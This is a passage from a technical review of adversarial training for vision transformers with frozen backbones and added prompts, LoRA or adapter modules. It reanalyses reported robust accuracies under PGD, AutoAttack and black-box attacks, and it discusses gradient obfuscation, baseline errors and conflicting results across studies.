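Eskandar and colleagues also tried two black-box attacks, which don't use the target network's internals. RayS submits altered images and uses only the class the network predicts for each. AdaEA builds perturbations using an ensemble of other, normally trained networks and relies on those perturbations to also fool the target.

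| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-10 | CW | AutoAttack | RayS | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, ordinary adversarial training | 94.84 | 3.04 | 0.67 | 1.70 | 5.06 | 66.55 |
| Prompts, TRADES | 92.64 | 3.17 | 1.85 | 4.20 | 11.71 | 66.27 |
| Prompts, MART | 52.28 | 12.10 | 9.62 | 15.25 | – | – |
| Prompts, NFGSM | 77.95 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.03 | – | – |
| ADAPT-CE | 79.05 | 38.27 | 35.94 | 19.90 | 43.05 | 58.21 |
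| ADAPT-KL | 68.43 | 40.21 | 35.90 | 18.05 | 40.09 | 52.06 |
| All weights, ordinary adversarial training | 82.42 | 53.41 | 46.67 | 34.77 | – | – |
| All weights, TRADES | 84.02 | 54.19 | 47.45 | 36.48 | 56.78 | 61.73 |

The values are accuracies in per cent, and every prompt model in the table also has a trained patch embedding. The PGD-10 and CW attacks run through the complete network. CW here is PGD with a different loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others. NFGSM is adversarial training with a single attack step from a strongly randomized starting image.

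RayS, an attack that uses no gradients, also reduced ordinary adversarial training with prompts to 5.06% accuracy, while ADAPT-CE kept 43.05%. This makes it hard to argue that the prompt-aware attack was unfair to the baseline.

The order reverses under AdaEA, with 66.55% for the baseline and 58.21% for ADAPT-CE. This is partly because the baseline starts from a much higher clean accuracy. It loses 28 points under AdaEA, while ADAPT-CE loses 21. Anyone who tested only with transferred perturbations would still have picked the wrong model as more robust.

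PGD on the frozen backbone is also a transfer attack, since it builds perturbations on one network and applies them to another. The baseline lost less than five points under this attack, far less than under AdaEA, even though the backbone is much more similar to the prompted network than AdaEA's ensemble is. This is probably because the baseline had already trained on perturbations built on the backbone.

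### Is this gradient obfuscation?

Eskandar and colleagues attribute the false result to gradient obfuscation. The term comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences that seem to withstand gradient-based attacks only because their gradients are useless to an attacker. Seven of the nine defences it examined from one conference relied on this effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, separates three causes: shattered gradients, random gradients, and gradients that explode or vanish. Gradients are shattered when something in a defence makes them missing or incorrect, for example an operation without a derivative or numerical instability.

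Eskandar and colleagues diagnose shattered gradients, arguing that the gradient is incorrect and doesn't properly increase the loss. This diagnosis fits recognized symptoms, since FGSM did more damage than PGD, and black-box attacks did more damage than the attack they call white-box, meaning one with full knowledge of the model. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as a strong sign of obfuscated gradients.

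But the prompted network does not have shattered gradients. Prompts are constant vectors that enter a differentiable attention layer, and ten PGD steps using the gradient of $f(\theta_p, x)$ reduce the baseline's accuracy to 3.04%. The incorrect gradient is the true gradient of a different function, $f(x)$. Using the correct function also removes the black-box symptom. RayS, a black-box attack, leaves the baseline at 5.06%, so the white-box prompt-aware PGD attack does more damage, as it should.

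How the baseline was wrong becomes clearer from the explanation that Eskandar and colleagues give for the RayS result. They suppose that the cause is training on attacks "generated using the gradient of the naturally trained frozen ViT". If so, the baseline never went through adversarial training in the usual sense, which attacks the network as training updates it. An attack on a frozen network doesn't respond to anything the prompts learn. Apart from the random starting noise, it produces much the same perturbation for an image in the last epoch as in the first. (If the attack used the trained patch embedding or head, it would change a little, but it would still ignore the prompts.)

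This kind of training is closer to data augmentation. The prompts learn to classify one particular set of altered images, so they score highly when tested on similar ones. This may also explain the FGSM result. The baseline had trained on images altered in many small steps, while one full-size step moves nearly every pixel value to the edge of its permitted range and so produces an image less like those it trained on.

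The study's pseudocode covers only ADAPT's own training step, so it doesn't show how the baselines were run. Taken literally, it also moves the prompts in the direction that raises the loss and computes the attack from the raw gradient instead of its sign, but both are probably notation errors.

The ADAPT paper concludes that existing defences break down when combined with prompt tuning, so a new loss is necessary. Another explanation is that the baselines contained an error in the attack, and ordinary adversarial training would have worked if PGD had run through the whole prompted model. The evidence fits the second explanation better, partly because ADAPT-KL is nearly identical to TRADES. Yuan and colleagues also trained UniPELT, which combines LoRA, adapters and prefix prompts, with ordinary PGD-10 adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and it kept 44.63% accuracy under AutoAttack. UniPELT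 doesn't test prompts alone, but its prompts plainly didn't make ordinary adversarial training fail.

Training the same prompts with cross-entropy on prompt-aware PGD images alone would settle the question, but Eskandar and colleagues' tables do not include this experiment. It would differ from ADAPT-CE only in omitting the loss on clean images, so a result near 3% would be very surprising.

The study's warning holds under either interpretation. This mistake is easy to make with any kind of module, for instance by generating adversarial images once from a public backbone and reusing them for every set of modules.

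The absence of symptoms such as a strong FGSM attack can also be misleading. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examined the use of five common characteristics of gradient obfuscation as a complete test. It studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the characteristics don't cover every case. A defence can therefore pass all five checks and still owe most of its apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients.

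### ADAPT's AutoAttack figures

Eskandar and colleagues report in their abstract a robust accuracy of about 40% from tuning about 1% of the parameters, measured with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. When AutoAttack replaces PGD-10, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 38.27% to 19.90% for ADAPT-CE and from 40.21% to 18.05% for ADAPT-KL. On CIFAR-100, it falls from 22.15% to 7.92% for ADAPT-CE.

Taken at face value, this means that about half of ADAPT's measured robustness was false, just as the baseline's was. However, the AutoAttack column has problems too, and they are clearest in the rows for full adversarial fine-tuning. With ordinary adversarial training of all weights, Eskandar and colleagues report 82.42% clean accuracy, 53.41% under PGD-10 and 34.77% under AutoAttack. Yuan and colleagues trained all weights of a ViT-B on the same dataset and report 82.83% clean accuracy, 52.85% under PGD-20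 and 48.26% under AutoAttack. The two models have almost the same clean and PGD accuracy, but the first loses 18.6 points from PGD to AutoAttack and the second only 4.6. On Imagenette, Eskandar and colleagues report an even larger drop, from 53.4% to 16.33%, for full fine-tuning with TRADES, whereas Yuan and colleagues lost about one point with ordinary adversarial training.

For the weak models, the AutoAttack column is wrong in the opposite direction. Prompts trained with MART score 12.1% under PGD-10, 9.62% under CW and 15.25% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, prompts trained with TRADES and NFGSM also score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, as do those trained with MART and NFGSM on the other two datasets. This should hardly ever happen, because AutoAttack is an ensemble that includes two improved versions of PGD. It doesn't include PGD-10 itself, so it could occasionally fail on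 an image where PGD-10 succeeds, but a three-point reversal on 10,000 test images is far too large for chance.

Small reversals occur elsewhere. In Yuan and colleagues' results, the weakly robust Aurora model on CIFAR-10 scores 39.87% under AutoAttack and 38.50% under 20-step CW, but none of their models scores higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

One possible cause is that AutoAttack ignored the prompts, since Eskandar and colleagues mark PGD-10 and CW as adaptive in their main table but not AutoAttack. But this can't be the whole explanation. The model trained with prompts and ordinary adversarial training withstood attacks on the frozen network, yet its accuracy fell to 1.7% under AutoAttack. Ignoring the prompts also wouldn't affect full fine-tuning, which uses none. This is a guess, but a mismatch in how the program scaled or resized images for AutoAttack could distort the results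 for both strong and weak models.

ADAPT's real robustness is therefore uncertain, but two estimates both put it below 40%. If the AutoAttack column is right, it is slightly under 20% on CIFAR-10. If ADAPT behaves like the LoRA, UniPELT and FullLoRA models of Yuan and colleagues, which scored 2 to 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under CW, it is in the low thirties. Both versions of ADAPT score 40% or more under RayS, which suggests that much of the robustness is real, although RayS is a weaker test than a good gradient attack.

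### BPDA and ZOO on FullLoRA

Yuan and colleagues ran two extra attacks meant to expose useless gradients. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces any operation without a usable derivative with a smooth approximation. ZOO estimates the gradient without backpropagation, by changing pixel values slightly and observing how the network's outputs change.

For FullLoRA on a ViT-B and CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 51.50% under PGD-20, 51.04% under PGD-100, 47.65% under BPDA, 46.97% under AutoAttack and 59.46% under ZOO. ZOO reduced a normally trained ViT-B to 1.32%, so the attack works. It lowered FullLoRA's accuracy less than PGD did, as expected when the true gradient is informative. Going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy by only 0.46 percentage points, which suggests that PGD-20 had nearly converged.

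The BPDA result is weaker evidence. FullLoRA consists of matrix products and a layer normalization, which are all differentiable, so BPDA has no non-differentiable operations to replace and should amount to PGD with different settings. Its result lies between those of PGD-20 and AutoAttack, as would be expected from a somewhat stronger PGD attack.

The comparison with full adversarial fine-tuning is more convincing than either attack alone. Full fine-tuning scored 49.63% under BPDA and 61.38% under ZOO, about two points above FullLoRA each time, and the gap was between one and two points under PGD-20 and AutoAttack. If FullLoRA's robustness came from a defect in its gradients, ZOO should have lowered its accuracy and sharply widened the gap to full fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues found much the same pattern on a ViT-S and on Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows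 of the image.

### Checking a reported number

A robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy should first raise suspicion. PGD at the usual radius lowers the accuracy of an adversarially trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 by some 30 points or more, but it lowered the false baseline's accuracy by less than five.

A paper should state that the attack's gradient passes through every trained part, including the prompts, adapters or LoRA updates and any change to the patch embedding and head. "White-box PGD" is too vague, because Eskandar and colleagues obtained both 90.3% and 3.04% from attacks that fit this description. The number of steps also matters, and a test with many more steps than the training attack should give nearly the same result.

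An AutoAttack figure is better evidence of robustness than a PGD figure if the whole column is plausible. The AutoAttack figure should be no higher than the PGD figure for the same model, and the row for full adversarial fine-tuning should be close to what other studies find, which is in the high forties for a ViT-B on CIFAR-10. If that row is far off, the figures for the module methods are probably wrong too, and even the differences between them may be unreliable. A black-box attack that queries the model itself is a useful additional test, and accuracy under it should be higher than under a white-box attack. Transferred perturbations are a poor substitute, because a model with almost no real robustness kept 66.55% accuracy under AdaEA.

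## Benchmark comparisons with full adversarial fine-tuning

At least four studies adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 both in full and with most of its weights frozen, and evaluated the results with AutoAttack. In three of them, modules with more than four million trained parameters scored 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points lower than full adversarial fine-tuning. In the fourth, ADAPT by Eskandar and colleagues, prompts scored almost 15 points lower. These gaps are hard to interpret because the full fine-tuning results differ across the four studies by almost as much.

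### ViT-B on CIFAR-10

The table below gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, both in per cent. The gap is the AutoAttack accuracy of full fine-tuning minus that of the method in the same study.

Two of the studies mainly promote their own methods. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* combines several defences, but its comparison includes modules trained with plain PGD. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* trains a small subset of the backbone's weights and adds no modules. It also tests DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into magnitude and direction and applies the low-rank update to the direction.

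| Study | What training changes | Trained parameters (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | All weights | 85.15 | 82.83 | 48.26 | – |
| | FullLoRA | 4.85 | 87.16 | 46.97 | 1.29 |
| | LoRA | 4.72 | 84.11 | 45.13 | 3.13 |
| | UniPELT | 11.42 | 84.63 | 44.63 | 3.63 |
| | Aurora | 0.09 | 76.09 | 39.87 | 8.39 |
| *Hyper Adversarial Tuning* | All weights | 85.15 | 87.22 | 48.55 | – |
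| | LoRA | 9.36 | 87.87 | 47.25 | 1.30 |
| | FullLoRA | 9.40 | 87.62 | 47.14 | 1.41 |
| | Aurora | 7.56 | 87.21 | 47.10 | 1.45 |
| *Sparse Fine-Tuning* | All weights | 85.2 | 85.04 | 41.16 | – |
| | Selected backbone weights | 3.1 | 82.55 | 41.61 | −0.45 |
| | DoRA | 4.8 | 80.16 | 40.29 | 0.87 |
| | LNLoRA | 4.8 | 79.59 | 39.07 | 2.09 |
| | LoRA | 4.7 | 79.51 | 38.63 | 2.53 |
| Eskandar and colleagues | All weights | 86 | 82.42 | 34.77 | – |
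| | Every-layer prompts and patch embedding | 0.82 | 79.05 | 19.90 | 14.87 |

Unlike the other entries, the prompts in the last row were trained with the ADAPT-CE loss rather than plain PGD training, because ordinary adversarial training of prompts had failed in that study. The study's AutoAttack figures are doubtful, but the gap is almost the same under PGD-10, at 15.14 points (53.41 − 38.27).

The small number of trained parameters can explain only part of this. The version of Aurora that Yuan and colleagues tested has about a ninth as many trained parameters and lost 8.39 points. Prompts therefore seem to use parameters less effectively than low-rank updates, although the results come from different studies with different loss functions.

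### Unequal baselines

Full adversarial fine-tuning reached 48.55% in one study and 34.77% in another, a difference of 13.78 points, although the procedure, type of network and images were nominally the same. Without the 34.77% figure from Eskandar and colleagues, whose full fine-tuning looks normal under PGD-10, the remaining baselines still differ by 7.39 points. The LoRA model of Yuan and colleagues reached 45.13%, four points above the 41.16% for full fine-tuning in *Sparse Fine-Tuning*, but comparing these results across studies would compare training recipes rather than modules.

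Several differences could be responsible. All three remaining studies trained for 40 epochs, but the initial learning rate for full fine-tuning was 0.1 in two of them and 0.04 in *Sparse Fine-Tuning*. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning* also lowered the rate earlier, after epochs 28 and 36 instead of 35 and 38. The normally trained networks also differed, with clean accuracies of 98.65%, 97.52% and 96.26% on CIFAR-10. None of the studies varies these settings one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

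A weak baseline can also make a module method look better on clean images. Yuan and colleagues found that FullLoRA was over four points more accurate on clean images than full fine-tuning, which would be a good tradeoff for losing 1.29 points of robust accuracy. But full fine-tuning in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning* reached 87.22% clean accuracy, with slightly higher robustness than in Yuan's run. Against that baseline, FullLoRA's clean-accuracy advantage shrinks to 0.40 points. Most of the original advantage probably came from a full fine-tuning run that lost more clean accuracy than necessary.

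The negative gap in *Sparse Fine-Tuning* needs similar caution. Tuning only the selected weights beat full fine-tuning by 0.45 points, or 45 of 10,000 test images, and the paper does not report the spread over repeated runs. It attributes the result to robust overfitting, in which a network fits the attacked training images so closely that its accuracy on attacked test images suffers. If that is right, the full fine-tuning baseline could have been stronger. Full fine-tuning with the MART loss reached 44.73% in the same set-up, which also suggests this.

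Other backbones give sparse training no such advantage. On a ViT-S and a Swin-B it fell behind full fine-tuning by 2.06 and 2.72 points under AutoAttack. (The paper's text puts the remaining difference on these two networks at about one point, but the figures in its own results range from 1.1 to 2.7 across the four attacks.)

Reported training times also conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained FullLoRA in about 75% of the time full fine-tuning took, whereas *Sparse Fine-Tuning* found LoRA 46% slower than full fine-tuning, though it used 6% less peak memory.

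### FullLoRA against plain LoRA

Yuan and colleagues found FullLoRA 1.84 points more robust than LoRA on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation across five FullLoRA runs was 0.09 points, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. The two later studies didn't reproduce an advantage of this size. FullLoRA scored 0.11 points below LoRA under AutoAttack in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning*, and LNLoRA scored 0.44 points above LoRA in *Sparse Fine-Tuning*.

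In the first of these reruns, the ranking of the methods depends on the attack. Under PGD-20, FullLoRA reached 50.96%, ahead of full fine-tuning at 50.25% and LoRA at 48.63%. Under AutoAttack, FullLoRA fell to 47.14%, slightly below LoRA at 47.25% and 1.41 points below full fine-tuning at 48.55%.

The modules in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning* were also larger. The paper gives a default rank of 16, at which LoRA on the usual five matrices per layer would have 2.36 million parameters. But it reports 9.36 million, close to what rank 64 would need. Extra modules and normalizations may improve plain LoRA less at that size.

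The rerun in *Sparse Fine-Tuning* may have tested only part of the FullLoRA design. It compares LoRA with LNLoRA and doesn't specify whether the patch embedding and head also received modules. The reported parameter share, 5.6% of the network, is weak evidence that they didn't. Adding about 0.08 million normalization parameters to LoRA's 4.72 million gives 4.80 million, or 5.6%, while the complete design has 4.85 million, or 5.7%. The evidence is weak because these shares differ only in the last printed digit.

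Results on other backbones follow the same division between studies. These are the gaps to full fine-tuning under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in percentage points:

| Backbone | Study | LoRA | FullLoRA or LNLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 47.34 million weights | Yuan and colleagues | 4.85 | 1.27 |
| Swin-B | Yuan and colleagues | 3.49 | 2.36 |
| ViT-S, 21.4 million weights | *Sparse Fine-Tuning* | 5.56 | 5.17 |
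| Swin-B | *Sparse Fine-Tuning* | 6.07 | 6.08 |

The two ViT-S rows describe different networks with the same name. The Swin-B rows are hardly more comparable, since the normally trained Swin-B had a clean accuracy of 97.88% in one study and 87.26% in the other. Still, plain LoRA lost more on both smaller networks and on Swin-B than on ViT-B in the same study. Measuring the gap only on ViT-B would therefore make LoRA look somewhat better than it generally is.

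### The effect of rank

Yuan and colleagues also trained FullLoRA at four ranks on ViT-B and CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning reached 48.26% under AutoAttack in the same experiment.

| Rank | Trained parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gap under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 | 84.52 | 49.26 | 45.10 | 3.16 |
| 16 | 2.46 | 85.93 | 50.33 | 45.82 | 2.44 |
| 32 | 4.85 | 87.12 | 51.38 | 46.94 | 1.32 |
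| 64 | 9.62 | 86.82 | 51.50 | 47.12 | 1.14 |

At rank 8, FullLoRA matches the robust accuracy of plain LoRA at rank 32 with about a quarter of the parameters. Doubling FullLoRA's rank to 16 adds 0.72 points, and doubling it again to 32 adds 1.12. Going from 32 to 64 adds only 0.18 points, about twice the standard deviation between repeated runs, and slightly lowers clean accuracy. Raising the rank further seems unlikely to close the remaining one-point gap with full adversarial fine-tuning.

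However, the experiment doesn't rule out rank as a cause of the remaining gap. The paper gives a single learning rate of 5 for FullLoRA. A higher rank adds more terms to the product $BA$, so the same rate can produce a larger total change to the weights. Hu and colleagues included the factor $\alpha/r$ in LoRA to compensate, but Yuan and colleagues' formula has no such factor. The rank-64 modules may have needed a different learning rate to perform best.

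Aurora's two results fit the same pattern of fast early gains. It lost 8.39 points with 0.09 million parameters and 1.45 points with 7.56 million in the other study. But in *Sparse Fine-Tuning*, the number of trained parameters mattered little. Training 1% of the candidate weights gave 40.82% under AutoAttack and training 7% gave 41.68%, compared with 41.16% for full fine-tuning. Predicting the gap therefore requires knowing which parameters are trained, not just how many.

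### Datasets with more classes

CIFAR-10 is the easiest case for LoRA. Yuan and colleagues repeated their comparison on four other datasets, with these results for ViT-B (clean accuracy first, then AutoAttack):

| Dataset | All weights | LoRA | FullLoRA | LoRA's gap | FullLoRA's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.83 / 48.26 | 84.11 / 45.13 | 87.16 / 46.97 | 3.13 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.02 / 27.49 | 63.91 / 22.53 | 61.23 / 25.80 | 4.96 | 1.69 |
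| TinyImageNet | 44.79 / 22.07 | 45.12 / 18.42 | 45.25 / 20.80 | 3.65 | 1.27 |
| Imagenette | 93.40 / 67.60 | 94.00 / 60.00 | 93.48 / 64.02 | 7.60 | 3.58 |
| ImageNet | 73.82 / 47.39 | 73.84 / 42.32 | 73.98 / 45.17 | 5.07 | 2.22 |

When the baseline is low, a gap in percentage points understates the relative loss. LoRA kept 94% of the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but only 82% on CIFAR-100 and 83% on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, despite its 1,000 classes, LoRA lost only about a ninth of that accuracy. FullLoRA kept 97% on CIFAR-10 and about 94% on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

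The gaps are largest on Imagenette, but they amount to few of its 500 test images. LoRA's deficit of 7.60 points is 38 images, which is probably more than chance. FullLoRA's deficit of 3.58 points is about 18 images and could be mostly noise.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning* also reports results on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning reached 64.14% clean accuracy and 22.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 60.78% and 19.76% for LoRA, 61.05% and 19.80% for LNLoRA, and 62.60% and 21.80% for the selected weights. Under AutoAttack, LoRA and LNLoRA both trail full fine-tuning by about 2.8 points, so the normalization again has no visible benefit.

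The absolute accuracies in the ImageNet row are not safe to compare with ImageNet results elsewhere, because the attack radius is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues state one radius, 8/255, for all their attacks, while ImageNet studies usually use 4/255, which makes the task much easier for a model. A robust accuracy of 47.39% across 1,000 classes is surprisingly high for 8/255, since the same procedure reached only 27.49% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The backbone may have benefited from learning the ImageNet classes in pretraining, or the ImageNet runs may have used the smaller radius. All three models presumably faced the same attack, so the gaps between them should hold either way.

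Even the gaps on ImageNet vary with the attack. FullLoRA trails full fine-tuning by 3.69 points under PGD-20, 1.51 under PGD-100 and 2.22 under AutoAttack. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of full fine-tuning by 3.44 points, but that of FullLoRA by only 1.26. On CIFAR-10, the extra steps changed each model's accuracy by less than half a point. PGD-20 evidently had not converged on the fully fine-tuned ImageNet model, so AutoAttack gives the better comparison.

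### The conflict on TinyImageNet

On TinyImageNet, the studies disagree about whether LoRA works at all.

| Clean / AutoAttack | Yuan and colleagues | *Sparse Fine-Tuning* |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 44.79 / 22.07 | 58.82 / 14.92 |
| LoRA | 45.12 / 18.42 | 55.53 / 4.89 |
| FullLoRA or LNLoRA | 45.25 / 20.80 | 56.03 / 5.73 |
| Selected backbone weights | – | 54.40 / 14.34 |

FullLoRA scored 1.27 points below full fine-tuning in the original study. In the rerun, LNLoRA scored 9.19 points below it, a loss of almost two thirds of the baseline's robust accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning* interprets the larger gap as a limitation of low-rank updates and predicts that they will become less adequate as a task moves away from the pretraining data.

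This interpretation has two problems. First, TinyImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so its content is closer to the pretraining data than CIFAR-10's is, yet LoRA lost only 2.53 points on CIFAR-10 in the same study. Second, Yuan and colleagues reached 18.42% with plain LoRA at the same rank, 32, on the same type of backbone. Unless that result is wrong, rank 32 is enough to avoid a collapse.

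The parameter count suggests that the rerun may have left the patch embedding and head without LNLoRA modules, but that can't be the main reason the results conflict. Plain LoRA also scored differently, at 18.42% in one study and 4.89% in the other, even though its parameter count is the same in both and it covers neither layer in the original study.

**Image size.** *Sparse Fine-Tuning* used images of 64 × 64 pixels and patches of 8 × 8, which gives 64 patches. Yuan and colleagues state an input size of 224 pixels for TinyImageNet. With the usual 16 × 16 patches, their network would have 196 patches per image and could represent more detail. Their training times make this doubtful, however. Dividing the hours for full fine-tuning by the number of training images gives:

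- CIFAR-10, with 64 patches: 0.80 seconds per image over the whole run
- TinyImageNet: 0.83 seconds
- Imagenette, at 224 pixels: about 2.4 seconds
- ImageNet, at 224 pixels: about 2.3 seconds, counting all four GPUs

Imagenette and ImageNet took about three times as long per image as CIFAR-10, as expected with three times as many patches. TinyImageNet took the same time per image as CIFAR-10. At 224 pixels, the TinyImageNet run should have lasted around 65 hours, but it lasted 22.96. The reported 85.37 million weights are also closer to the total for a network with 8 × 8 patches (about 85.4 million) than for one with 16 × 16 patches (about 85.95 million). It is very likely that both studies used inputs of about the same length and that image size doesn't explain the conflict.

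The largest known difference between the original study and the rerun is the learning rate. Yuan and colleagues trained LoRA and FullLoRA at a rate of 5 and the full network at 0.1. *Sparse Fine-Tuning*, which reran the comparison, reports a single initial rate of 0.04. This is 125 times lower than the original rate for the modules, but only 2.5 times lower than the original rate for full fine-tuning.

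The mathematics of LoRA shows why equal rates are unequal treatment. Suppose that the layer computes $Wx + sBAx$, where $s$ is a scaling constant, and that $u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With learning rate $\eta$, full fine-tuning changes $W$ in its first step by

$$-\eta\, u x^\top .$$

LoRA starts with $B = 0$, so its first step changes only $B$. The resulting change to the combined weight matrix is

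$$-\eta\, s^2\, u x^\top A^\top A .$$

Common LoRA code draws the entries of $A$ evenly from the interval between $-1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs. Each of the $r$ rows then has a squared length of about 1/3, and the rows are nearly perpendicular to one another. Multiplying by $A^\top A$ therefore keeps only the part of $x$ that lies in $r$ of the $k$ directions, and shrinks that part to a third. For a typical $x$, the first LoRA step is smaller than the full step by a factor of

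$$\frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\frac{r}{k}} = \frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\frac{32}{768}} \approx 0.07$$

if $s = 1$. In other words, at the same learning rate LoRA begins about 15 times more slowly. The difference shrinks as $B$ grows and $A$ begins to train, but it makes a much higher rate for LoRA look sensible.

Modules that train too slowly would stay close to the pretrained network, with high clean accuracy and little robustness. The LoRA model in the rerun fits this pattern, with 55.53% accuracy on clean images and 4.89% under AutoAttack. The methods that change backbone weights directly did not collapse at a learning rate of 0.04.

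Other results count against this explanation. The rate was also 0.04 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where LoRA lost less than three points. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning* gives a single initial rate of 0.1 for its experiments, yet its LoRA model lost only 1.30 points. A scaling constant $s$ could explain this small loss, because the step grows with $s^2$. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning* includes such a constant in its formula but doesn't give its value, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning* doesn't mention one.

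For now, the collapse looks more like a consequence of the training settings than a limit of rank-32 updates, but only one group has obtained the small gap. Training LoRA on TinyImageNet at several learning rates would probably settle the question. Accuracy on attacked training images would also help, since low accuracy would suggest that the modules had not learned enough and high accuracy would suggest overfitting. Neither paper reports these results.

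The full fine-tuning runs also differ considerably in how they trade off clean and robust accuracy. One has 14 points more clean accuracy and the other has 7 points more robust accuracy, so part of the conflict does not come from the added modules.

### Adapters, prompts and the choice of checkpoint

These comparisons include bottleneck adapters only as one component of UniPELT. Yuan and colleagues trained more than twice as many parameters with UniPELT as with LoRA, but UniPELT was less robust on every dataset where they tested both. Under AutoAttack, it trailed LoRA by 3.63 points on CIFAR-10, 5.42 on CIFAR-100, 5.03 on TinyImageNet and 12.20 on Imagenette. This doesn't show that adapters are worse than LoRA, because UniPELT also contains prefix prompts and gates and was trained at a different learning rate.

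A direct comparison comes from Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. They adversarially trained six sets of parameters on ViT-B and Swin-B:

- all weights
- an adapter after the feed-forward network in every layer
- LoRA on the query and value matrices
- the bias terms of the existing layers
- every-layer prompts
- the classification head alone, known as linear probing

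All six methods trained the head. The attack, PGD-7 at 8/255, ran through the complete model, including its modules. The experiment was repeated from two kinds of pretrained checkpoint, one with normal pretraining on ImageNet and the other with adversarial pretraining.

When training started from the normal checkpoints, full fine-tuning was the most robust method on both architectures and on both datasets in this test, CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 (object photographs in 256 categories). On Caltech256, every method with a frozen backbone stayed below 20% accuracy under PGD-10. Linear probing stayed below 5% on both datasets. Starting from CLIP, a model with normal pretraining on a much larger dataset, didn't help, which agrees with Mo and colleagues' earlier finding that more normal pretraining data brought no further gain.

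Hua and colleagues conclude that these methods need a robust checkpoint, a much more pessimistic view than FullLoRA's gap of 1.29 points suggests. Differences in which modules are adapted probably explain some of the disagreement. At equal rank, LoRA on two attention matrices has a quarter as many parameters as LoRA on five matrices per layer, and it leaves the feed-forward networks unchanged. The larger losses on CIFAR-100 suggest that the dataset matters too.

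The ranking changed when they started from adversarially pretrained weights. These are averages over CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, with a newly initialized random head:

| Trained parameters | ViT-B, clean / PGD-10 | Gap | Swin-B, clean / PGD-10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 80.17 / 44.15 | – | 85.19 / 54.13 | – |
| Adapters | 83.14 / 49.57 | −5.42 | 85.24 / 54.22 | −0.09 |
| LoRA | 82.63 / 50.72 | −6.57 | 83.52 / 53.57 | 0.56 |
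| Biases | 82.69 / 50.07 | −5.92 | 84.88 / 54.69 | −0.56 |
| Every-layer prompts | 82.09 / 50.52 | −6.37 | 84.99 / 55.23 | −1.10 |
| Head alone | 81.89 / 42.02 | 2.13 | 82.98 / 45.89 | 8.24 |

The gaps are for PGD-10, and a negative value means the method was more robust than full fine-tuning. On ViT-B, adapters, LoRA, biases and prompts all beat full fine-tuning by more than five points. The four methods differ by little more than one point, so the type of module mattered far less than the checkpoint.

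Hua and colleagues trained prompts successfully with ordinary adversarial training, using an attack that included the prompts. This also bears on the claim by Eskandar and colleagues that prompts need a special loss. For Swin-B on Caltech256, Hua and colleagues compared normal and adversarial fine-tuning from the same robust checkpoint and attributed 78% of the prompts' final robustness to the adversarial fine-tuning rather than to the checkpoint. The share was 99% for full fine-tuning and 13% for tuning the head alone.

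These shares suggest why freezing helps when the backbone is already robust. Full fine-tuning on clean images erased nearly all of the checkpoint's robustness, and adversarial fine-tuning had to rebuild it. Training only the head can't damage the backbone's features, and on Caltech256 it gave the highest robust accuracy of all six methods. On CIFAR-10, whose small images differ more from the pretraining data, the head alone couldn't adapt the features well enough and fell far behind.

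But full fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because its head was randomly initialized. Early in training, such a head sends gradients into the backbone that have little to do with the new task, and full fine-tuning applies them to every robust weight. Hua and colleagues therefore first trained the head alone on attacked images, then started the other methods from that trained head. Over five datasets, this raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points on average, and full fine-tuning became the best method again.

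Producing the robust checkpoint requires adversarially training a whole network on a large dataset. As an indication of the time involved, the ImageNet run of Yuan and colleagues took 207 hours on four GPUs, compared with about 11 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10. Modules still save storage, because many tasks can share one robust backbone just as they can share a normal one. For a single task with only a normal checkpoint available, full fine-tuning remains the safer choice if robustness matters most.

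## Changing the adversarial loss and combining several defences

Most of these comparisons trained the modules only with cross-entropy loss on PGD images, so that loss, rather than the frozen backbone, could explain part of their gap to full adversarial fine-tuning. Three studies also trained the same modules with other losses. LoRA still did worse than full fine-tuning in two of them, but matched or beat it in the third. The third study also introduces HyperAT, which combines several defences and is reportedly more robust than full fine-tuning. Most of HyperAT's advantage seems to come from one of the losses it combines.

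### The same modules under other losses

Besides TRADES and MART, one study uses DKL (decoupled Kullback-Leibler divergence), a 2023 loss that splits the KL penalty into a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels. These are the results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second:

| Study | Loss | All weights | LoRA | LoRA's gap | LoRA's gap with plain PGD training |
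|---|---|---|---|---|---|
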